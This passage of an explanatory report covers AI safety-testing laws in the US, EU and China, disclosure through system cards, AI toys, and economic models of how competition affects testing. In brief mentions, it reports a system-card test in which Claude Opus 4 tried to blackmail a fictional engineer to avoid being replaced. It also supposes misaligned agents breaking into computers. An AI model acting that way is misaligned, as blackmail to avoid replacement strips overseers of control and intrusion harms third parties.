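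New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a similar law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because the leading developers operate in all three states.

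Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says that frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, a statement from the sponsor's side, adds that developers must publish the audit reports with sensitive parts removed. They must also report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

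The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which may not involve attacking a model. A developer with a lenient framework could pass by following it. Developers now replace their models every few months, so an annual audit will also come after many of the releases it concerns. The fines are unlikely to deter anyone. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so even the smallest company that needs an audit would pay at most 0.6 percent of a year's revenue for each later violation.

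In September, the sponsors of the three state laws urged the leading developers to agree on a slower pace that outsiders could verify, because they thought AI was probably advancing faster than governments could act (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Giving the federal government access to a model before release is still voluntary.

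### China's question banks

China sets numerical pass marks, which the American laws avoid. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. A technical standard from 2024, which became a national standard in November 2025, describes the tests. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies use it to prepare their applications.

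The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 percent of the chatbot's answers must be acceptable. A second bank contains at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse. The company tries at least 300 of these, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent. A third bank contains at least 500 questions that the chatbot should answer, including some about Chinese politics, history and religion. The chatbot may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of 300.

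The limit on refusals stops a chatbot from passing by refusing everything. But the pass marks are low for a test of rare, severe failures. A chatbot can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. One with a true failure rate of 11 percent, slightly over the limit, would have about a one in six chance of passing by chance alone. The company writes its own questions and could train the chatbot on them, although officials also test chatbots with their own questions.

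The Chinese tests also have a different purpose from OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Much of the question bank concerns what the government does not want people to read, and a chatbot could do well on it and still be very useful to a hacker. The standard is evidence that a state can require a test with a definite result before release, but not that the same method would work for dangerous capabilities.

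| Law | Tests | Publication | Outside check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Adversarial testing of models with systemic risk | Report to the AI Office, sometimes a public summary | Independent evaluators under the code, with exceptions | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Those in the developer's own framework | Framework and a report on each new model | None required | In force since January 2026 |
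| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | None required | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | Similar, plus an edited audit report | Annual audit | Starts January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| China's chatbot rules | Question banks with pass marks | No full public test report | Official review before launch | In force since August 2023 |

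### A talking teddy bear

A teddy bear with a chatbot inside falls under the rules for both groups of products. If an American company wants to sell one for two-year-olds, it must comply with the ban on small parts in toys for children under three, which CPSC's *FAQs Certification and Third Party Testing* lists. To simulate a child's rough handling, laboratory technicians drop a bear for this age group four times from about 90 centimetres, then twist, pull and squeeze its parts. The bear fails if a piece comes off and fits inside a cylinder 3.2 centimetres wide, about the size of a small child's throat.

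This is adversarial testing, and the law requires it. The company can't avoid it just by printing "3+" on the box, because the regulation names stuffed animals among the toys it covers and officials consider whether the stated age is reasonable. The laboratory will also test for hazards such as lead. It does not have to test the bear's conversation, because no federal toy standard governs what a toy may tell a child. Adding a new plastic eye later could require new laboratory tests, but switching to a different AI model would not by itself, even though the conversation may change completely.

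Consumer groups such as PIRG have done some of the missing tests themselves. Common Sense Media, another American non-profit, reported in January 2026 that 27 percent of the answers in its tests of AI toys were unsuitable for children. Such tests show that toys can reach shops with faults that a few hours of conversation would reveal. They don't measure how often a toy gives unsuitable answers in normal play, because the groups choose questions they think may cause trouble.

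FoloToy's response to the first PIRG report suggests such testing need not take long. The company withdrew its Kumma bear in November 2025, spent about a week reviewing and strengthening its safeguards, and put the bear back on sale. PIRG found improvements in Kumma a year later, which suggests the work did some good, though FoloToy may have made other changes in between. A week is a small delay for a toy maker, so the company could have done the same work before it sold the first bear.

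European law will cover more of the bear's risks over the next few years. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require its maker to protect it against unauthorized access. Such a rule might have helped customers of Bondu, an American maker of AI toys. In January 2026, two security researchers found that anyone with a Google account could open a website meant for parents and staff and read more than 50,000 of the toys' conversations with children. Bondu fixed the flaw quickly after they reported it. The Act would not stop the bear from discussing sex. From August 2030, a new EU toy regulation will require makers to consider the risks digital toys pose to children's mental health.

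### Late and missing system cards

Where the law doesn't require a test, outsiders depend on what the maker chooses to publish. The leading AI developers publish a great deal. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, is about 120 pages long and includes some embarrassing results, such as the model's attempts to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to replace it. Few makers of ordinary software would describe an unflattering test in such detail on the day they released the product.

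Developers have not always published these cards on time. In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a card. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish a report, including adversarial test results, for each major new model more powerful than the existing ones. A company spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn on April 2 that Google had tested the model before release and that the report was "forthcoming", but it had still not appeared a week later. The company would not say whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

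Google also told reporters that the release was experimental and that a card would come when the model became generally available. In mid-April it published a short card, which several experts found too thin to show how well Google had tested the model. The tests may have been good, so the episode is better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor testing. But before the card appeared, the public was already using the model, and outsiders had no published account of the tests to examine.

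Other developers did much the same that year. OpenAI published the card for Deep Research, a tool that writes reports from web searches, weeks after releasing it. Critics complained that Meta's safety report on Llama 4 was short and lacked detail. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which it presented as one of the best models in the world, and took more than a month to publish a card.

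California has since made some of this compulsory. A large developer must publish its report before or when it releases a new frontier model, so a repeat of the Gemini episode could be illegal. A company might still use Google's explanation that the version was "experimental", because California's definition of release excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. That argument would be weak if millions of people were using the model for ordinary work. Illinois will accept a system card for much of the information it requires, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

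The law sets a minimum for reports, but developers still differ in how open they are. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. In the December 2025 edition the average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each. Some of the fall came from harder questions, so it does not prove that companies became more secretive. The index also covers subjects such as training data and energy use, and a company could score well on those while testing its models badly.

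### What software makers publish

A few software makers, mostly companies that sell privacy or security, publish their penetration test reports. Examples include the password manager 1Password and the VPN provider Mullvad. Most others keep the reports private or show a summary to large business customers under a confidentiality agreement. This is understandable because a full report can tell attackers where to look, but there is less reason for secrecy once the company has fixed every flaw in the report.

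Software makers publish more than AI developers do about individual flaws once they have fixed them. Google lists the security fixes in each version of Chrome, and many flaws receive a public number and a severity score. The Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to describe the flaws they have fixed, including their severity and effects. AI developers have no equally thorough public record of jailbreaks. A researcher can therefore learn a lot about how OpenAI tested a model before release but little about each weakness found afterwards, while the reverse is usually true for a browser.

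This difference can mislead anyone who compares the two groups. Suppose two companies each have a product with 100 serious flaws. The first finds 80 and publishes 60, while the second finds 20 and publishes 2. A newspaper that counted published flaws might conclude that the first company was careless, even though it missed only 20 flaws and the second missed 80. The AI developer with the longest system card faces this problem. It also affects comparisons between AI and consumer software, because journalists can quote a model's worst test results from its system card but have no such document for a phone game.

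Comparisons of testing time are biased in the same way. OpenAI and METR published figures that show roughly how long METR had to test o3. Nobody publishes the corresponding figure for most apps, and for many of them it may be zero. If people compare a published figure of one week for an AI model with the testing they imagine a responsible software company does, AI will look worse than it should.

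Disclosure can also make AI developers look better than they are. They decide which tests to describe, and a card may leave out an experiment that was never finished or a risk that nobody examined. Even a long card from Anthropic doesn't cover the many small companies that build products on Anthropic's models and publish no tests. The BSIMM surveys also overrepresent the better software companies. A comparison based on these sources is therefore mostly between the most open AI developers and some of the better software companies.

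Compulsory reports could eventually give a fairer picture, because companies can't choose to report only their successes, but the public will see only part of them. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers report to the authorities, who keep many of the details confidential. California collects reports of critical safety incidents from AI developers and must publish a yearly summary from 2027, without naming the companies.

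## Why competition might shorten testing, and why it might not

Where the law sets no minimum, companies decide how much testing is worth the cost. That cost includes sales they may lose to rivals while testing, so people often blame competition for hasty releases. Whether competition is to blame depends on how much a company gains by releasing early and who pays when the product fails. Several models make these assumptions explicit, and in some of them a company releases too early even without rivals.

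### Selling first and patching later

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the classic account of hasty software, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson starts with three features of the market. A program is worth more to each user when many others use it. The first copy is expensive to make, and later copies cost almost nothing. Customers who have stored years of work in a program find it hard to leave. An early lead therefore tends to grow, and a company that spends six more months on security may lose its customers to a competitor. Anderson calls the resulting approach "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considers it perfectly rational in such a market. Strict security can also annoy the outside programmers whose apps make an operating system worth buying, which gives its maker another reason to postpone it.

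Anderson's company hurries because a competitor might get to market first. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) gives a reason to release early that applies even without competitors. In its model, a software firm chooses when to release a program and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. If a patch costs $1 million to write, that is $100 per customer for a firm with 10,000 customers, but only 10 cents for a firm with 10 million. A firm with a large market therefore does best to release early, with more bugs, and patch them later. A toaster maker that recalls a faulty model has to pay for every toaster, so a larger market doesn't lower its repair cost per customer.

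According to the 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, a software monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than is best for society, presumably because it can't charge customers for everything they would gain from using the program sooner. When Arora and his co-authors added a competitor, the firm with the more valuable product released earlier than a monopolist would and with more bugs, but it also spent more on patches. In this model, competition shortens testing but may still leave customers better off. That conclusion is much less reassuring for failures that a patch can't undo, such as the theft of medical records.

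There is some evidence for the claim about repairs. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* links a 10 percent increase in a firm's sales to patches released about 2.5 days earlier, and finds that greater competition leads to better service after release. The study covers patch times, so it can't show whether the same firms tested less before release.

Chatbots mostly run on the developer's own servers, which makes them even easier to repair. *Patching the Cloud* compares software that the vendor runs with software that customers install themselves. Although a vendor who runs the software bears more of the cost of its defects, the paper finds that this vendor does best to release earlier, with more defects, and to fix a smaller share of them. OpenAI's one-day rollback of GPT-4o shows how quickly a developer can make such a repair. The same reasoning supports testing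 open-weight models for longer, because their developers cannot make such repairs.

### Racing for a prize

Some models of AI development assume a far larger reward for being first. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine *n* teams trying to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

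A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the hostility between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, and this gives

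*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or total safety if the formula comes to more than 1. With *μ* = 1 and two teams that are as hostile as possible, *s* is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams it is 80 percent. If there are two teams and hostility falls by half, both choose total safety.

The race is usually more dangerous when teams know about capabilities. With *μ* = 2 and two fully hostile teams, the chance of disaster is zero if neither knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each knows its own, and 42 percent if each also knows the other's. A team that learns it is weak has reason to take risks, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. But when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the danger. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because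 only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the only drawback of precautions is that they slow a team down, so a team without rivals would choose total safety. Their model shows how competition could cause a disaster, but it can't show that competition causes poor testing in practice, because it leaves out every other reason a team might test too little.

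It also lets each team choose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can speed up or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the leading firm gets ahead of it. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Both firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, the leader waits for safety research to catch up out of self-interest, without a government order. At risk levels in between, either outcome can last.

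Firms benefit from waiting only if the risk is considerable. Suppose that racing together raises both firms' profits by 10 percent a year, and that safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. If both firms slow to the pace of safety research, they give up about 5 percentage points of profit growth a year. Slowing down together therefore leaves them better off only if racing carries an effective risk of disaster above 5 percent a year. Even then, each firm may race because it expects the other to.

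Openness helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model but mostly hurts in Armstrong's. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm that can hide its progress can build up a lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to break from a slower pace. Armstrong's teams can't respond to each other, so they can't use what they learn about each other to enforce restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that rivals can respond seems closer to the AI industry of 2026, in which the same few companies release new models every few months.

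Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate competition from another cause of haste, that each company bears only part of the danger it creates. In his illustrative case, three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interests. If full speed carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, removing competition first closes over 90 percent of the gap in risk between these two cases. But the share depends on which cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, it is 65 percent, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent.

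These shares are less reliable than they look because Gan assumes that companies put half of their computing power into research, then sets the strength of competition to whatever would make them do so. He therefore attributes to competition any haste that his other causes can't explain. He also holds safety effort fixed, so his model covers the speed of research rather than the length of tests. The model is still useful for assessing September's White House accord, because it implies that audits can reduce the risk but leave each company with as much to gain from going faster.

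### A game with two companies

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe hasty development as a possible collective action problem. In such a problem, everyone would be better off cooperating, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. The three researchers did not claim that AI companies were certainly in this position.

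Companies A and B are about to release competing models, and each can run a full test or a short one. The market will yield 20 in profit, or 10 each if they release together. If only one shortens its test, it releases first and gets 15, leaving 5 for the other. A fully tested model never fails, while a briefly tested one has a 30 percent chance of a failure that costs its maker 10, an expected cost of 3. The "Original game" column shows A's profit after subtracting this expected cost.

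| A's test | B's test | Original game | Failure costs 20 | Customers switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Short | Full | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Full | Short | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Short | Short | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In the original game, A earns 12 instead of 10 by shortening its test if B tests fully, and 7 instead of 5 if B doesn't. B faces the same payoffs, so both run short tests and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had tested fully.

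Now suppose a court makes the company pay its victims, so that a failure costs 20. The expected cost of a short test rises to 6, while the gain from releasing sooner is still 5, so a full test is now better for A whatever B does.

Customers can have the same effect without a court. In the last column, a failure again costs 10, but it also drives away customers worth another 10, who move to the rival if its own model hasn't failed. If only A shortens its test, it can expect to lose another 3 and ends up with 9. If only B shortens its test, A can expect to gain 3 and ends up with 8. A should again test fully whatever B does. Competition encourages full testing here because a company that tests fully can gain customers when its rival's model fails.

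Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation easier. Four of them change the payoffs. Companies can raise the reward for testing together (the 10), soften the loss from being the only one to test (the 5), reduce the gain from being the only one to rush (the 12), or make it worse when everyone rushes (the 7). The fifth is trust, which doesn't help in the original game because A gains by rushing even if it is sure that B won't. But suppose customers punish a company that tests less than its rival, so the 12 falls to 9. Then A should test fully if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, and rush if it thinks the chance is lower.

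Repeated releases also make cooperation easier. If A shortens its test and B responds by shortening its own from then on, A gains 2 once and loses 3 on every later release. But B can respond only if it learns that A tested for less time, and developers rarely publish how long they test.

People respond to their rivals in experiments that simulate a race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race in which two players choose "Safe" or "Unsafe" in every round. The unsafe choice always gives a higher immediate payoff, but adds to a risk that takes effect at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants took account of their opponent's earlier choices, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The participants had no customers, safety staff or lawyers, so the result is better evidence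 about the incentive than about what a company would do.

AI companies could also agree to test each other's models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, favours this because each company has its own blind spots, but warns that fear of antitrust law may deter companies. An agreement to delay a product can look like an agreement to restrict supply. He wants the US government to say which kinds of cooperation are legally safe. An agreement may also need enforcement. Askell and colleagues contrast the American nuclear industry's inspection body, which many consider a success, with the chemical industry's weaker programme. The nuclear body works with a government regulator that can punish plants, which may explain the difference. SAFA, the AI companies' planned standards body, would have no such regulator to support it.

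### Buyers, imitators and short delays

In many industries, companies benefit from moving quickly without releasing products recklessly. Askell and colleagues give the example of drug companies, which gain a great deal from reaching the market first. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers together make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. AI developers face these pressures too, but in 2019 Askell and colleagues judged them to be weaker.

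Buyers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. Anderson borrows the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, where only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will at first pay the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so buyers learn that only bad cars are on offer, and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, if customers can't tell a well-tested chatbot from a badly tested one, a careful developer can't charge more for its testing.

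Certificates are the usual remedy, but competition can weaken them too. Anderson describes how makers of security products began paying for their own official evaluations, which gave them a reason to look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. Government crash tests avoid this problem because the car maker can't choose the tester.

A more hopeful argument is that companies may copy a leader's good practice, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar document in May 2024. Customers, regulators and employees can ask why a company lacks something its rival has. But governments were also calling for such policies at the time, so the order of publication doesn't prove that anyone copied Anthropic. Imitation can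 also lower standards, since under its framework OpenAI can sometimes weaken its own safeguards in response to a less careful rival.

The incentive to rush also depends on how long the full test delays release. In the original game, a short test gave A a lead worth 5. If the full test takes only one more week, the company that releases first might get 11 of the 20 instead of 15. Its gain from rushing would then be 1, less than the expected cost of 3, and both companies would test fully with no change in the law. So competition is a fairly weak excuse for skipping a test that takes a few days, unless those days decide who wins the market.

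Competition may not lead companies to shorten testing, because those that arrive second can also do well. They can learn from the first company's research and mistakes, and see what customers want. Askell and colleagues present their analysis as a pessimistic case, and acknowledge that companies have less reason to cut safety if being first is worth little in AI. People can try another chatbot in a minute, but may be slower to leave one that has learned their habits and handles their email.

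### A company without rivals

A monopolist may also test too little if other people suffer from its failures. Anderson gives an example from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof fell on the customer, and meeting it was almost impossible. Because customers there had to pay for disputed withdrawals, the banks grew careless and eventually had epidemics of fraud, while American banks spent less on security and suffered much less fraud.

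Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, apply this idea to the choice between releasing an AI product now and testing it first. Suppose a safe product earns the company 1 and gives consumers benefits worth 4 in each of two periods. An unsafe product causes harm worth 100, of which the company pays 10. A test takes the whole first period and catches 80 percent of unsafe products. If both periods count equally, a monopolist skips the test when it thinks the chance that its product is unsafe is below 11 percent, but the test is worthwhile for society once that chance passes 6 percent. At 8 percent, the monopolist therefore skips a test that would benefit society.

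Raising the company's share of the harm from 10 to 20 brings the two limits together. Making it pay the full 100 would lead to too much testing. The company would test even when the chance was only 2 percent, and consumers would wait for a product that was probably safe. A monopolist can thus test too little or too much, which helps reconcile this result with the overcautious monopolist in *Sell First, Fix Later*. For the worst disasters, though, the law may not be able to make a company pay enough, because no company can pay more than it owns.

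Choi and colleagues then add a second company. Suppose that each product has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, that the two are so similar that both are safe or neither is, and that one period of testing would show which. Releasing immediately has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10, or −0.1, so the two companies together would do best to test. But a company that releases first and proves safe keeps more than half of the market. If it keeps 70 percent, the extra 20 points over an even split are worth 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. This exceeds the loss of 0.1, so both companies release untested products. If it keeps only 55 percent, the advantage is worth 0.045 and both test. At 58 percent, each company releases early only if it expects the other to, because they would then split the market and the expected loss.

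Competition can also make companies wait too long. When products are similar and testing reveals little, a company may prefer to wait for a rival to release first, then learn from that product's problems.

### What each explanation predicts

These explanations differ in what outsiders should observe.

| Situation | Race for the lead | Cheap repair | Harm falls on others | Customers punish failure |
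|---|---|---|---|---|
| A close rival is about to release | Shorter tests | Little change | Little change | Tests stay long |
| The company has no close rival | Longer tests | Tests stay short | Tests stay short | Shorter tests, as customers can't leave |
| The maker can't repair the product after release | Little change | Longer tests | Little change | Somewhat longer tests |
| A law requires the same tests of everyone | Companies welcome it | Companies resist it | Companies resist it | Little effect |

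The row about the law follows from the two-company game, in which a rule forcing both companies to test fully would raise each one's profit from 7 to 10. A company's support for such a rule isn't conclusive evidence that it faces the game's incentives, because large companies may also like rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow.

If the race explanation is right, we would expect companies that have fallen behind to cut their tests more than companies with a comfortable lead. If companies test too little because others bear the harm, we would expect a company to test less carefully for faults that endanger strangers than for faults that annoy its customers, whether or not it has rivals. In a real race to the top, companies would adopt a leader's stricter tests before any law required them, and would keep those tests after falling behind.

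If a game studio racing a competitor to the Christmas season tests for longer than an AI developer in an equally close race, rivalry alone can't explain the gap in testing time between AI and other products. Something else would have to explain it, such as how much the maker gains by being first or how much a failure would harm it.

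## The evidence on competition, and the rival explanations

Theoretical models can show how competition might shorten testing, but not whether it does. AI companies often say that rivals limit how careful they can be, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have written this concern into their safety policies.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires for a type of capability if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability of that type without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its own safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

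The argument behind the clause is about marginal risk, the extra danger that one more model adds. If a rival's chatbot already gives anyone good instructions for making a poison, ChatGPT's refusals prevent very little, because a poisoner can use the rival's chatbot instead. The argument is weaker for harm that a model causes by its own actions. If OpenAI's agents break into other companies' computers, they do just as much damage whether or not a rival's agents do the same. The condition about overall risk should therefore rule out most uses of the clause for misaligned agents, though OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

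The clause shows that OpenAI expected a competitor's conduct to affect its own standards. But it covers safeguards and does not allow OpenAI to test less. The framework's reason for faster testing is technical. Advances in reasoning let OpenAI produce better models more often and with less training, so it wants automated tests that can keep up. This only partly explains the haste, because a company doesn't have to release every improvement as soon as it has one, and competition is an obvious reason to do so.

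### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic used to promise more. Its May 2025 policy described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which implied a temporary pause in training if the company's models outpaced its safety procedures. Even the 2025 policy included a footnote that let Anthropic consider weaker safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

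On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with two lists. One covers what it plans to do regardless of its competitors, and the other covers what it thinks the whole industry should do but won't promise to do alone. Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

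Anthropic also wrote that this situation had not yet arisen. It was preparing for a conflict it expected between safety and competition. In announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had been able to put its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in place alone and at reasonable cost.

Anthropic gave other reasons in the announcement. It had found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and away from regulation. Some of the strictest protections might also be impossible for any company to build alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report's judgement that security against the most capable governments is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Only part of this is about competition,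 because a company with no competitors would also have trouble with ambiguous thresholds and attacks by foreign governments.

An appendix to the policy describes what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors. Two of them depend on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Condition | Anthropic's commitment |
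|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model or will very soon, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close to one | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
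| A competitor has a better protection | Strong evidence shows a significant improvement that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival. The first applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, and a single careless competitor is enough to cancel the second. Yet companies have the most reason to cut corners in this kind of race. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, and it clarified in April that it remains free to do so (Anthropic, 2026). That leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

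These terms come from version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic does not seem to have replaced it since. In mid-November, Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found that the latest entry on the company's policy page was its August risk report. The terms may soon matter, because Anthropic told investors in a November 10 filing that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models rather than current ones. It said it was still "evaluating the implications". The first situation in the table would also require clear evidence that OpenAI, among others, was not close behind, and such evidence would be hard to find.

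Critics differ on how much the change matters. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, though, it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also gives Anthropic credit for admitting the change in advance, but considers it a broken promise that people had relied on. He thinks it will make it harder for companies to reach agreements with each other and with governments. In a second post on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he describes the new policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

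His point about agreements fits the version of the two-company game in which trust matters. If Anthropic keeps its promises only until competition becomes intense, OpenAI has less reason to rely on them, even if Anthropic had good reasons to drop this one.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several rival companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,171 signatures. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. They write that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

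The AI workers do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option of slowing down later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The Meta scientist's involvement is a little surprising, since Meta's chief executive opposes common safety standards. OpenAI and Anthropic told CNN that they supported the general aim, while Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

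Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* interprets the statement as describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies rush although both would do better if both waited. The signatories know the industry well, and many have worked under the pressure they describe. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording. The statement is therefore partly a company's account of itself and shouldn't count as a thousand independent observations.

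### How much such statements prove

These documents are good evidence that people in AI companies think about their rivals when they set safety policy, but weaker evidence that rivals cause poor testing. A company that merely preferred not to wait would give much the same explanation as one that could not wait, because blaming competitors sounds better than admitting it wants the revenue. None of the documents includes the length of a test, the number of testers, or an example of a test that a company would have run if it had had no rivals. *Pacing the Frontier* is also about the speed of research, which a company could slow down while still testing its products badly.

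In November 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that every company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself would try a 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The wait he proposed for everyone is about four to six times as long as the one Anthropic would accept alone. Competition is the natural explanation for much of this difference, but Anthropic may also have wanted a short trial to find out how the rule works, and proposing a law is easier than accepting a delay that starts next month.

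Launch dates also suggest that companies watch each other. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day in February 2026. A company can choose a date with a rival in mind and still test properly if it finishes early and holds the model back until then. It is harder to believe that OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, because members of the safety team said the launch date had put pressure on their one week of tests. GPT-4o is probably the best single case for the claim that competition shortened a test, but it is only one case, and nobody has shown that Google's conference determined the date.

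### Companies that slowed down anyway

Competition has not made delay impossible. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, when Anthropic had just updated its own best models. Anthropic released version 5.2 of those models in November, after what it called longer testing with more kinds of evaluation. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* attributes this explanation to Dianne Penn, who leads research product management at Anthropic, and describes an increasingly competitive market. Penn did not say how much longer the tests had lasted.

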